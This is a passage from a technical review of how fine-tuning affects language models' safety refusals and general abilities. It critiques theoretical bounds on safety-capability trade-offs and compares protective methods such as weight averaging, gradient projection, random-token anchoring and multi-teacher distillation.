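This proof compares the tuned model with an imaginary hybrid that gives the domain answers to every domain prompt and the safety answers to all others. The hybrid has the lowest possible domain loss. Its safety loss is also the lowest possible except on shared prompts, where the KL term measures the excess. The tuned model can't have a higher combined loss than the hybrid or a safety loss below the minimum, so its domain loss can exceed the hybrid's by at most λ times the hybrid's excess safety loss.

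Suppose that 10% of the safety data consists of questions about lethal doses that also appear in a hospital's training data. On these questions, the safety data has a refusal 90% of the time and the hospital's data 10% of the time. The KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats

so with λ = 0.5 the domain gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.76 ≈ 0.088 nats.

We can compare this limit with the exact answer if we also assume that the shared questions make up 10% of the hospital's data and that the only difference is whether to refuse. The best model then refuses the shared questions with probability (0.1 + 0.9λ)/(1 + λ) and handles all other prompts perfectly.

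| λ | Refusals on shared questions | Domain gap, in nats | Chen and colleagues' limit on it | Gap on the safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.019 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.101 | 0.879 | 0.006 |

The limit holds in every row, but is about five to nine times the real loss. At λ = 5, it is also five times what the hospital would lose if the model followed the safety data completely.

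The limit also doesn't depend on how common the shared questions are in the domain data. If they made up 0.1% of the hospital's data instead of 10%, its domain gap could not exceed 0.002 nats, but the limit at λ = 0.5 would still be 0.088.

### Can one model fit both datasets?

If the two datasets share no prompts, the theorem implies no loss of domain performance. A model could then learn medicine perfectly and keep its safety behaviour, with any λ above zero. Most domain datasets share few if any exact prompts with safety data, so the theorem seems to imply that specialising involves almost no trade-off.

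This follows only because the proof assumes that the hybrid model exists, which requires a single setting of the parameters that gives the right answers for all prompts. The paper's written assumption is weaker. It requires only that some setting gives the right answers for each prompt, and that setting can differ between prompts.

A model with one parameter shows that the weaker assumption isn't enough. The parameter sets a single probability of refusal for all prompts. The ideal probability is 0.9 on safety prompts and 0.1 on domain prompts, and the datasets have no prompts in common. The model can match either dataset alone. But at λ = 0.5 the best compromise is to refuse every prompt with probability 0.37, which gives a domain gap of 0.19 nats, although the theorem's bound is zero.

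Real language models have far more freedom than this, but they also use the same parameters for different prompts, and small ones may lack the capacity to fit everything. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training on dialogue summaries weakened refusals, and the cause can't have been contradictory answers to the same prompts. The theorem's definition of overlap therefore leaves out the kind of damage developers most need to predict.

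### Keeping the parameters close

The other strategy needs no safety data. It minimises the domain loss while keeping the parameters within a distance ε of their starting values. For safety, Chen and colleagues prove that

G_s ≤ G_s(starting model) + L × ε

where L is the largest rise in safety loss per unit of distance anywhere within that range. The result follows almost directly from the definition of L. Unlike the theorem on overlap, it does cover damage through shared parameters. It also covers any drift caused by the curvature of the domain loss, as long as the model stays within ε.

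L is hard to find because it has to allow for the worst direction. In the earlier Fisher rule example, an update of length 0.1 in the sensitive direction raised the loss by 0.5 nats, so L is 5 and the limit for an update of that length is 0.5 nats in any direction. To calculate L for a real model, a developer would need the maker's safety data and a way to search billions of directions. Chen and colleagues don't estimate L.

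Their theorem on domain performance under this strategy is

G_f ≤ G_f(starting model) − ‖g‖² / (2L′)

Here g is the gradient of the domain loss at the starting model, and L′ is an upper bound on that loss's curvature. Training is therefore guaranteed a minimum gain, which is larger when the gradient is steeper.

This can't be right for every ε, because a model that is allowed to change only slightly can learn very little. The proof takes one gradient step of length ‖g‖/L′ from the starting model and relies on the tuned model being at least as good as the model this step produces. The comparison works only if the step stays within the permitted distance, a condition the theorem omits.

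Take a model with one parameter θ that starts at 0, and a domain loss of ½(θ − 1)². Both ‖g‖ and L′ are 1, so the theorem promises a gain of 0.5 for any ε. With ε = 0.1, the lowest loss the model can reach is 0.405, a gain of only 0.095. When the full step doesn't fit, the same argument gives a correct version:

gain ≥ ε × ‖g‖ − ½ × L′ × ε²

This equals 0.095 in the example. The corrected formula also shows the trade-off, since a smaller ε lowers both the limit on lost safety and the guaranteed domain gain.

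Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of this strategy. In both Llama models, it improved safety but lowered accuracy on all four datasets. In Qwen 8B trained on science questions with written reasoning, it made both safety and accuracy worse. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much safety a method can lose but doesn't guarantee that the method will do better than ordinary training.

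### What the Llama 2 experiments tested

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 7B, but their experiments measured forgetting of general instructions rather than refusals or harmful answers. They first trained the base model on Orca, a general instruction set with answers written by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on other instructions, code edits or reasoning problems, and measured how much its loss on Orca rose.

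In one experiment, the developers' substitute for Orca was Alpaca, with either its original answers from an older OpenAI model or new answers from GPT-4 to the same prompts. At every λ above zero, the GPT-4 answers preserved the model's performance on Orca better than the original answers did, and replaying Orca itself preserved it best. This is good evidence that the source of the replayed answers matters, as the safety theorem suggests.

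The evidence on context overlap is weaker. With Orca as the penalty data, a model trained on code edits came closest to the domain performance of an unconstrained model, while one trained on Alpaca fell further short. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's prompts being more like Orca's. But only identical prompts enter the theorem's formula, and they didn't measure how many there were. The datasets also differ in other ways. For example, edited code may repeat much of the prompt, which would make it easy to predict regardless of overlap.

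Limiting how far the parameters could move kept the loss on Orca low but allowed less domain learning than the penalty did. Both strategies used LoRA at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, one-fifth of the lowest rate in the range that Biderman and colleagues found to work best, so better settings might change the comparison.

### Similarity to real safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested a related idea with real refusals. They safety-trained their own versions of Llama 2 so that they could control the safety data. For each version, they picked either the examples most similar to a later training task, the least similar, or a random set from 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal state at the end of each example. Then they fine-tuned each version on Alpaca or on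 dialogue summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers afterwards.

| Model and later task | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

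Safety data that resembled the later task gave weaker protection in all four rows and in four more comparisons with 1,000 examples. Across the eight comparisons, the most and least similar sets differed by about 6 points on average. In the larger model, part of this difference existed before fine-tuning, when the versions with similar data were already 5 or 6 points less safe. Using all the safety data helped more than using only the least similar 5,000 examples.

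Hsiung and colleagues measured lost safety, mostly without replaying safety data. The theorem on context overlap concerns lost domain performance when a developer does replay that data, so their result doesn't confirm it. Springer and colleagues doubt that similarity is a reliable guide, because earlier studies found that one task's effect on another varies widely and that natural measures of similarity predict it poorly. A hospital could use similarity to choose between two starting models, if their makers disclosed the safety data, but not to calculate how many refusals the chosen model would lose.

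### Averages can hide failures

Even a tight bound on the average safety gap could allow a large loss of safety on some prompts. In the lethal-dose example with λ = 0.5, the gap on the safety data averages 0.062 nats, but all of it comes from the shared questions, which the model refuses 37% of the time instead of 90%.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) states the general result that if the average loss per prompt may rise by μ, the loss on a share α of prompts can rise by more than τ whenever α × τ is less than μ. An average limit of 0.1 nats therefore permits a rise of nearly 10 nats on 1% of prompts. A rise of 10 nats makes the safe answer about 22,000 times less likely.

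They propose limiting the share of failures directly. For each safety example, let the degradation be the rise in the loss on its safe answer since the starting model. Training must then satisfy

share of safety examples with degradation above τ ≤ α

Gradient descent can't use this condition directly, because each example either counts or doesn't. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a smooth function that is never lower, so satisfying the smooth version guarantees the original condition. At each step, their method leaves the domain update unchanged if it stays within the limit, and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings it within the limit.

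The developer sets this limit in advance, rather than having it result from the choice of λ. The guarantee holds for exact gradients and very small steps, and Entesari and Fazlyab note that gradient estimates from small batches can break it. It also covers only the examples in the safety dataset, so extending it to new harmful prompts requires a separate argument.

A single λ can also be badly matched to different kinds of prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) studied refusals in Llama 2 7B with one fixed penalty for safe and unsafe prompts. It reports that the penalty discouraged refusals of safe requests far too strongly and encouraged refusals of unsafe ones too weakly.

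### A bound on safe answers under RL

The results so far limit a loss in nats. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, instead derive limits on the share of safe answers, for RL with rewards that a program can check. As described earlier, RL with a KL penalty ideally produces a reweighted copy of the starting model. Here each way of answering has the weight

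w = exp(success rate / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The change in the share of safe answers is then

Cov(safety, w) / (average of w)

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Cho and colleagues present this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their derivation shows that it is exact, so it also shows when a loss is unavoidable. Suppose the starting model succeeds on half its attempts at a task, and 70% of its successful answers and 90% of its unsuccessful ones are safe, which makes 80% safe overall. With β = 1, RL raises the success rate to 73% and lowers the rate of safe answers to 75.4%. With a very weak penalty, nearly every answer succeeds, but only about 70% are safe.

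When the covariance is unknown, the worst-case limit on the change is the square root of the χ² divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. In this example the limit is 46 points, ten times the actual change. If the model had succeeded 10% of the time before training and always succeeded afterwards, the limit would be 300 points.

The theory treats each prompt separately, as Chen and colleagues' hybrid model does. On a harmful request for which RL gives no reward, w is the same for every answer, so the formula predicts no change. But RL on mathematics problems changes parameters that the model also uses to answer harmful requests, and the formula has no term for this. Cho and colleagues report that RL on mathematics and code kept or improved safety on five benchmarks. The result is encouraging and fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting, but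 the theorem can't explain it.

### How fundamental is the trade-off?

All four of Chen and colleagues' theorems are upper limits on how large a loss could be, so they do not show that a trade-off is unavoidable. A loss of zero satisfies all the limits on lost safety and domain performance, and showing that a trade-off is unavoidable would require proving that some loss must occur whatever the method. Yet Chen and colleagues describe the theorems as characterising the "fundamental limits" of the trade-off, and in a July 2025 conference talk, *There's No Free Lunch in Safety in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen offered to explain the root causes of "fundamental trade-offs". Anwar and colleagues point to an established trade-off in control engineering, where designing a controller to withstand the worst disturbances makes it perform worse on average.

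The lethal-dose example does contain an unavoidable loss, although Chen and colleagues don't derive it. On the shared questions, the domain gap and the safety gap must add up to at least 0.74 nats for any model, because a model can't refuse the same questions both 10% and 90% of the time. As with the contradictory standards described earlier, this minimum would disappear if the prompts stated who was asking.

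Much of the safety loss seen in practice may come from poor training choices rather than an inherent trade-off. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often the case. In its experiments with harmless data, choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps lowered the rate of unsafe responses from a starting level of 16%.

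The fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues seems to be the only candidate for a lower bound when the data is harmless and contains no contradictory prompts. Besides having the weaknesses described earlier, the law covers only the loss on ideal answers. That loss can rise because a model words its refusals differently, even if it refuses as often as before. No published theorem seems to prove that training a real language model on ordinary domain data must reduce its refusals by some minimum amount.

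## Which protective methods follow from the theory, and do they work?

Since no theorem shows that old behaviour must be lost, developers have good reason to look for ways to preserve it. They can keep the parameters near their starting values, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and low learning rates do; remove the harmful part of each update; or hold the model's outputs steady while the parameters change freely, as replay does. Newer methods use the same ideas but need less old data.

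### Averaging the weights

The cheapest method comes after training. The developer mixes the weights of the starting and tuned models,

θ = (1 − α) × θ_start + α × θ_tuned

and picks the α that gives the best balance on a set of tests. The quadratic rule suggests why this could work. If the rise in the old loss grows with the square of the distance moved, going only a fraction α of the way leaves α² of it. If the domain loss is also quadratic and the tuned model sits at its lowest point, the mixture keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the domain gain. At α = 0.5, that would be 75% of the gain for 25% of the forgetting.

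In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a range of mixtures on Qwen3-VL 2B, a model that takes both pictures and text. They had trained it with RL on Navigation, a task in which the model lists the moves needed to cross a grid. Training raised its accuracy on Navigation from 3.5% to 78.7% but lowered its score for counting objects in pictures from 82.5% to 71.3%. The table compares the quadratic prediction with the shares of that gain and loss calculated from the paper's scores.

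| α | Gain kept, predicted | Gain kept, measured | Loss remaining, predicted | Loss remaining, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 69% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 90% | 36% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 83% | 64% | 89% |

Both the gain and the loss are more sudden than the rule predicts. The scoring may explain part of this, because an answer counts only if the whole path is right, so a steady improvement in single moves can produce a jump in complete paths. The counting figures are also noisy. But on questions about everyday photographs, the half-and-half mixture scored 38.3%, well below both the starting model (58.4%) and the tuned model (59.2%). This is one result from one run, but it is consistent with a loss function that isn't quadratic between the two models.

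Averaging dilutes whatever training added, including safety. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, preference training for safety raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 56.6 to 97.7, but cut its instruction-following score from 67.3 to 41.2. Averaging brought instruction-following back to 63.4, recovering 85% of the loss, but lowered the refusal score to 73.2, giving up 60% of the gain. When a developer specialises a model that was already safe, averaging should instead help to restore refusals.

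### Removing part of each update

Gradient projection works during training. Before each step, it removes the part of the update that would change the loss on examples of old abilities. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, called OGPSA, calculates one gradient for each ability the developer wants to protect, and turns these into unit vectors u₁, u₂, … at right angles to each other. If g is the training gradient, the model then follows

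g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂ − …

This leaves the loss on the protected examples unchanged to first order. The paper also proves that, of all directions that do so, this one lowers the training loss fastest.

First-order protection can miss harm to an old task that the model already does perfectly, because the loss gradient on that task is zero. The projection then has nothing to remove, and all the harm comes from the quadratic term. In the earlier two-parameter example of safety drift, safety depended only on s, which started at its best value. A projection calculated only at the start removes nothing, and the safety loss reaches 0.5 nats at time 1. By time 0.25, s has drifted to 0.006 and the safety gradient points along s. If the developer recalculates the projection then, it blocks any further drift and the safety loss stays at 0.002 nats.

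Experiments with OGPSA also showed that the directions have to be recalculated regularly during training. When the researchers recalculated them every five steps of preference training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.35% on a test of obscure facts, about the same as before training. When they calculated them only once, it scored 1.50%, no better than with no protection.

These experiments protected general capability during safety training, the reverse of domain fine-tuning. OGPSA protected two abilities, helpfulness and truthfulness, using 200 examples for each. The next table gives Qwen's scores after SFT followed by preference training for safety.

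| Method | Refusing harmful requests | Instruction-following | Obscure facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| No protection | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

OGPSA kept the safety gain and almost all of the instruction-following ability, though its MMLU score was the lowest of the five. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following still fell by nearly ten points, compared with 24 points without protection.

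The paper's headline figure, an average gain that rises from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen, is less informative. It averages percentage changes across ten tests, so tests with very low starting scores dominate it. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement come from the obscure-facts test, where the difference is between answering 0.5% and 3.0% of questions correctly.

The choice of protected examples also matters. When truthfulness was the only protected ability, the score for obscure facts recovered, but instruction-following ended lower than with no protection. A hospital could try OGPSA with refusals and everyday tasks as its protected examples, but it would have to list in advance everything it wants the model to keep. SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

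### A collapse that the average hides

Kumar and colleagues note that nobody can make such a list for a general model. They used RL to train Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on Navigation, medical picture questions or visual puzzles, and tested each model on ten unrelated benchmarks. In one Navigation run, the counting score fell by 40.5%, but better scores in mathematics and general picture questions offset the loss, so the average change across the ten was +0.4%. In 20 of the 68 runs that learned their domain well enough to be included, the worst benchmark fell by more than 20% even though the average fell by less than 5% or rose.

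The largest fall in counting was 67.4%, in a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 99.8% on the medical questions. All ten of that model's scores fell, by 36% on average, so this case doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues' description of falls this large as hidden behind flat averages.

They propose the worst-k curve to expose such losses. The developer sorts the percentage changes from worst to best and plots the mean of the k worst for every k, so a loss confined to any single ability appears at the left end. For the Navigation run above, the curve starts at −40.5%, reaches −27.0% at k = 2 and −21.3% at k = 3, and ends at +0.4%, the average of all the changes.

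Picking the worst of ten noisy scores also exaggerates forgetting. The starting model's 28.0% on one chart-reading test has a standard error of 2.8 points, a tenth of the score, so a model that forgot nothing could easily show a worst change of −5%. A fall of 40% is much larger than that, but the difference between −4% and −9% may be noise.

### Holding outputs steady on random text

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), needs no examples of old abilities. It uses 1,280 "anchors", each a string of 2,048 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Before training, the starting model processes every anchor once and predicts the next token at each position. Training then adds a penalty for departing from those predictions.

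The penalty doesn't compare probabilities token by token, as KL does. A language model represents each token v as a vector e_v, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. CFA calculates the average vector that the model predicts,

μ = Σ_v p(v) × e_v / √d

where d is the length of the vectors, and penalises

λ × average of w × ‖μ_current − μ_start‖²

The weight w is largest where the starting model spread its probability over a few plausible tokens. Moving probability from one word to a near-synonym barely changes μ, so the penalty is small, whereas KL ignores the similarity between the two words. Qwen3-VL has about 152,000 tokens and vectors of at most 4,096 numbers, so the probabilities can change in more than 147,000 independent ways that leave μ the same and that the measure therefore misses. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a useful tolerance for paraphrase.

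The next table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter model on Navigation, and the largest fall on any benchmark across all nine combinations of domain and model size. The last column leaves out runs that didn't learn the domain well enough. GSPO is an RL method closely related to GRPO.

| Method | Navigation accuracy | Worst benchmark | Worst in any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 78.7% | −27.9% | −53.2% |
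| GRPO with a KL penalty | 75.7% | −33.2% | −36.0% |
| GSPO with EWC | 51.1% | −17.0% | −94.1% |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.6 | 71.5% | −10.1% | not tested |
| GSPO with the same penalty on real examples | 85.7% | −14.1% | −20.2% |
| GSPO with CFA | 87.0% | −3.5% | −9.1% |

CFA had the smallest loss and the highest accuracy, and added about 11% to the time per step. Three runs with different random seeds gave the same ranking by worst benchmark for the methods they covered. On medical questions, CFA cut the worst fall from 43.1% to 5.1% in InternVL3.5 1B and from 48.0% to 3.6% in a small Gemma 4 model.

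Kumar and colleagues report that adding CFA to SFT cut the worst fall from 78.8% to 9.1%. The 9.1% figure is too low, because their scores show counting falling from 82.5% to 66.9%, a relative fall of 18.9%. The improvement is still large in exchange for 2.6 points of medical accuracy.

### Why random tokens can protect real abilities

The explanation uses the quadratic rule again. For a small parameter change Δθ, the change in outputs on the anchors is about Δθᵀ G_anchor Δθ, and the change on inputs that need some old ability is about Δθᵀ G_ability Δθ. Kumar and colleagues define the transfer coefficient κ as the largest possible value of

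(Δθᵀ G_ability Δθ) / (Δθᵀ G_anchor Δθ)

over the directions in which training moves. If the anchor penalty, leaving out λ, ends at ε, the old ability's outputs have changed by at most κ × ε, to second order.

Suppose training moves the parameters in two directions. The ability has sensitivities of 4 and 1 in these directions, and the anchors have sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. Then κ is 2, and a penalty of 0.01 limits the change to 0.02. If the anchors had no sensitivity in the second direction, κ would be infinite and the penalty would put no limit on the change.

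So anchors need to respond to the same parameter changes as the old abilities, but they don't have to look like them. Real examples of reading documents respond strongly to changes that affect document reading, and perhaps not at all to changes that affect something else. Random tokens respond a little to almost everything. Kumar and colleagues prove that choosing meaningful anchors can improve on random ones by at most a limited factor, and predict that random anchors should overtake real ones once there are enough of them. In the Navigation experiment, the worst changes were:

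| Number of anchors | Real examples | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | −9.3% | −14.6% |
| 640 | −25.5% | −8.6% |
| 1,280 | −14.1% | −3.5% |
| 2,560 | −13.3% | −3.3% |

The crossover occurs where the theory predicts, but coverage does not easily explain the sharp fall at 640 real examples. The larger sets contain the smaller ones, so they should respond to at least as many directions.

On six further benchmarks, the models trained with the two kinds of anchor got worse at different tasks. The model with real anchors kept its ability to read text in pictures, which its anchor examples covered, but lost 6.5% on diagrams, which they didn't cover. The model with random anchors lost 7.4% on reading text in pictures and at most 0.9% on anything else.

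The theory doesn't fully cover the method's main results. The anchors contain no pictures, so they never pass through the part of the model that processes images. If training changes that part, κ is infinite for abilities that depend on it. CFA still protected the model's ability to count, perhaps because most of the damage was in the part that processes language.

### Where random anchors aren't enough

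Kumar and colleagues also prove that random anchors can prevent side effects that the new task doesn't need, but not a conflict between the new task and a closely related old ability. If learning a domain requires the model to read a symbol in a new way, any old task that uses the symbol will change too. Preserving the old reading takes real examples that show when it still applies. For example, RL on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped cut a text-only model's score on ordinary school mathematics from 25.5% to 13.8%, and CFA isn't designed to prevent that. A medical or legal model therefore still needs replay or careful testing for the abilities most similar to its domain.

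The evidence for CFA comes mainly from vision-language models. RL caused much smaller losses in four text-only models, where the largest drop on any benchmark was 7.2%. CFA reduced that drop to 1.7%, and it reduced a 4.2% drop in another run to 2.7%. These gains are useful but too small for single runs to establish firmly.

The effect on safety is almost untested. One text-only model refused 98.3% of harmful requests both before and after RL on school mathematics, so there was no drop in refusals for CFA to prevent. Kumar and colleagues warn that preserving the starting model's behaviour doesn't make that behaviour safe.

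### How far does the quadratic rule hold?

CFA recalculates the model's outputs at every step, whereas EWC relies on sensitivities measured once at the start. To test whether this difference matters, Kumar and colleagues derived a radius around the starting model within which the quadratic rule is guaranteed to be accurate. They then tracked an RL run on Navigation, and the model left this radius within about the first 120 of 600 steps.

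In this run, however, the rule remained fairly accurate outside the radius. At step 60, when the model was still inside, the quadratic estimate of the anchor penalty was 4% too low. At step 600, when the parameters were three times as far from their starting values, it was 5% too low. Leaving the radius doesn't imply failure, but accuracy is guaranteed only inside it, so Su and Zhang's warning about leaving the tested region still applies.

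This makes it harder to blame EWC's worst result on stale sensitivity measurements. In the 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical images, EWC's score for reading documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to the frozen sensitivities, but they didn't measure how accurate EWC's penalty was. The model still scored 70.7% on describing charts, so it may have started answering document questions in a format the grader rejected.

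### Using the model as its own teacher

On-policy training tends to limit forgetting, but RL gives the model only one reward per answer, while self-distillation gives it feedback on every token. In self-distillation, one copy of the model, the student, answers a question. A second copy, the teacher, is given the same question with added help, such as a worked solution, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of its own answer. Li and colleagues' finance experiment, in which a specialised copy taught a second copy, showed that a related method can cause less forgetting than plain SFT. Shenfeld's group reported in a 2026 paper that self-distillation taught new skills while preserving old ones.

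Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that these benefits may not last. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, using either GRPO or a self-distillation method called SDPO. SDPO did better at first, scoring 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the starting model. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before training. The GRPO model finished above the starting model in every category.

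The early lead in mathematics may partly reflect a change in how the model answers, rather than greater mathematical skill. SDPO also raised the mathematics score by 15 to 23 points when the model trained only on science, tool use or programming.

SDPO's results depend heavily on how the developer updates the teacher. If the teacher moves 5% of the way towards the student at every step, it picks up the student's mistakes and trains the student on them. After training on mathematics this way, the model averaged 65.3% on five tests, compared with 71.9% with a frozen teacher. Copying the student into the teacher every ten steps, and keeping the teacher fixed in between, gave the best average, 72.9%. In the four-stage experiment, the scores of the model with the fast-moving teacher fell to near zero after the third stage.

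Wang and colleagues explain the forgetting with a theorem about KL. In the earlier example with two right answers, A and B, KL(tuned‖starting) was 0.69 nats for the nearest always-right model and 3.0 nats for a model that always gave B. A teacher that has been given a solution using B may push the student to give B every time. According to the theorem, the excess, here 2.3 nats, equals the KL divergence from the teacher's target to the nearest always-right model. Training on the student's own answers doesn't remove this excess, because the teacher still determines which answer the student moves towards.

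The theorem proves that SDPO's target is farther from the starting model than it needs to be. That extra distance implies more forgetting only if the empirical forgetting law holds, and the law was unreliable across tasks. In these experiments, the largest losses came on tasks moderately similar to the training data, while very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. Linear regression gives the same pattern.

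Averaging a fine-tuned model with its starting model can recover some of the capability lost in training. An equal mix of the starting model and the SDPO model trained on mathematics scored 62.3% on graduate-level science, up from 58.7% for the SDPO model alone and close to the starting model's 62.9%. On logic puzzles, the mix scored 76.4%, up from 74.5% but still well below the starting model's 81.6%.

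### Restoring general capability afterwards

A developer can also let the model forget and repair it later. In multi-teacher distillation, the student begins as the specialised model and learns from two frozen teachers, the original general model on general prompts and the specialised model on domain prompts. The student writes an answer y, and each token gets the score

A = ln p_teacher(yₜ) − ln p_student(yₜ)

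Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely, which on average reduces KL(student‖teacher). This fits the two-mode theory of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, in which old behaviour survives if the training target includes it.

In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that the two teachers' gradients mostly pointed in opposing directions, so combining them in one update cancelled part of each. Their method, CaMOPD, alternates three steps of general recovery with one step of domain training and focuses training on the answers where student and teacher disagree most.

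A later method, UCMOPD, from *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, deals with misleading scores. Suppose the teacher considers four words equally good, at 25% each, and the student gives one of them 40%. Its score is negative, so ordinary training makes a perfectly good word less likely. UCMOPD rates the teacher's support for a token as

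s = min(1, p_teacher × e^H)

where H is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Here e^H is 4, so s is 1. The method keeps an update that raises a token with probability s and one that lowers it with probability 1 − s, so it never pushes this word down. It also samples some answers at a higher temperature, which makes unusual words more likely, and keeps those that contain strong positive scores.

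The table gives the average over 13 general tests before the slash and the average on the domain tests after it.

| Model | Role-play | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Original general model | 56.9 / 30.9 | 59.5 / 56.5 |
| Specialised by SFT | 41.1 / 41.1 | 50.0 / 61.0 |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 52.1 / 42.9 | 51.8 / 60.8 |
| CaMOPD | 54.3 / 45.0 | 54.3 / 59.4 |
| UCMOPD | 54.4 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 61.0 |

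The UCMOPD paper reports a role-play average of 41.2 for plain distillation, but the four individual scores average 42.9. UCMOPD's advantage over plain distillation in role-play is therefore about 2 points instead of the reported 3.8.

UCMOPD recovered 84% of the general capability lost in role-play training and 62% of that lost in medical training, without lowering the domain scores. Nearly three quarters of its medical advantage over plain distillation comes from two of the 13 tests, one of which measures instruction-following. Harder skills recovered only partly. The medical model's score on one set of competition mathematics problems fell from 45.0% to 28.3% after medical training, and UCMOPD raised it to 35.6%.

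None of the 13 general tests measures refusals. The fine-tuned model could in principle learn to refuse from the original model too, if the general prompts included harmful requests. The comparisons also leave out weight averaging, which a developer could try first because it requires no further training.

### Needs, guarantees and failures

| Method | What it needs | What the theory guarantees | Known failure |
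|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Both sets of weights and a test suite | Less forgetting, if the old loss is quadratic | Gave up 60% of a safety gain |
| EWC | Old data, to estimate sensitivities | An accurate penalty near the starting model, apart from interactions between parameters | One score fell by 94% |
| Gradient projection | Examples of each protected ability, and frequent recalculation | No rise in the protected losses, to first order | Directions calculated only once gave almost no protection |
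| KL replay | Old text, or text the model writes itself | None beyond text like the replayed text | A small, heavily trained model could not keep its English and learn Spanish |
| CFA | The starting model's predictions on random tokens | Change in an ability of at most κ times the penalty, to second order | Can't resolve conflicts with abilities close to the domain |
| Self-distillation | Worked solutions or other feedback | None against forgetting | Lost most of its tool use over four domains |
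| Multi-teacher recovery | The original and specialised models, with prompts for each | None for abilities the prompts don't cover | Left 38% of the loss from medical training |
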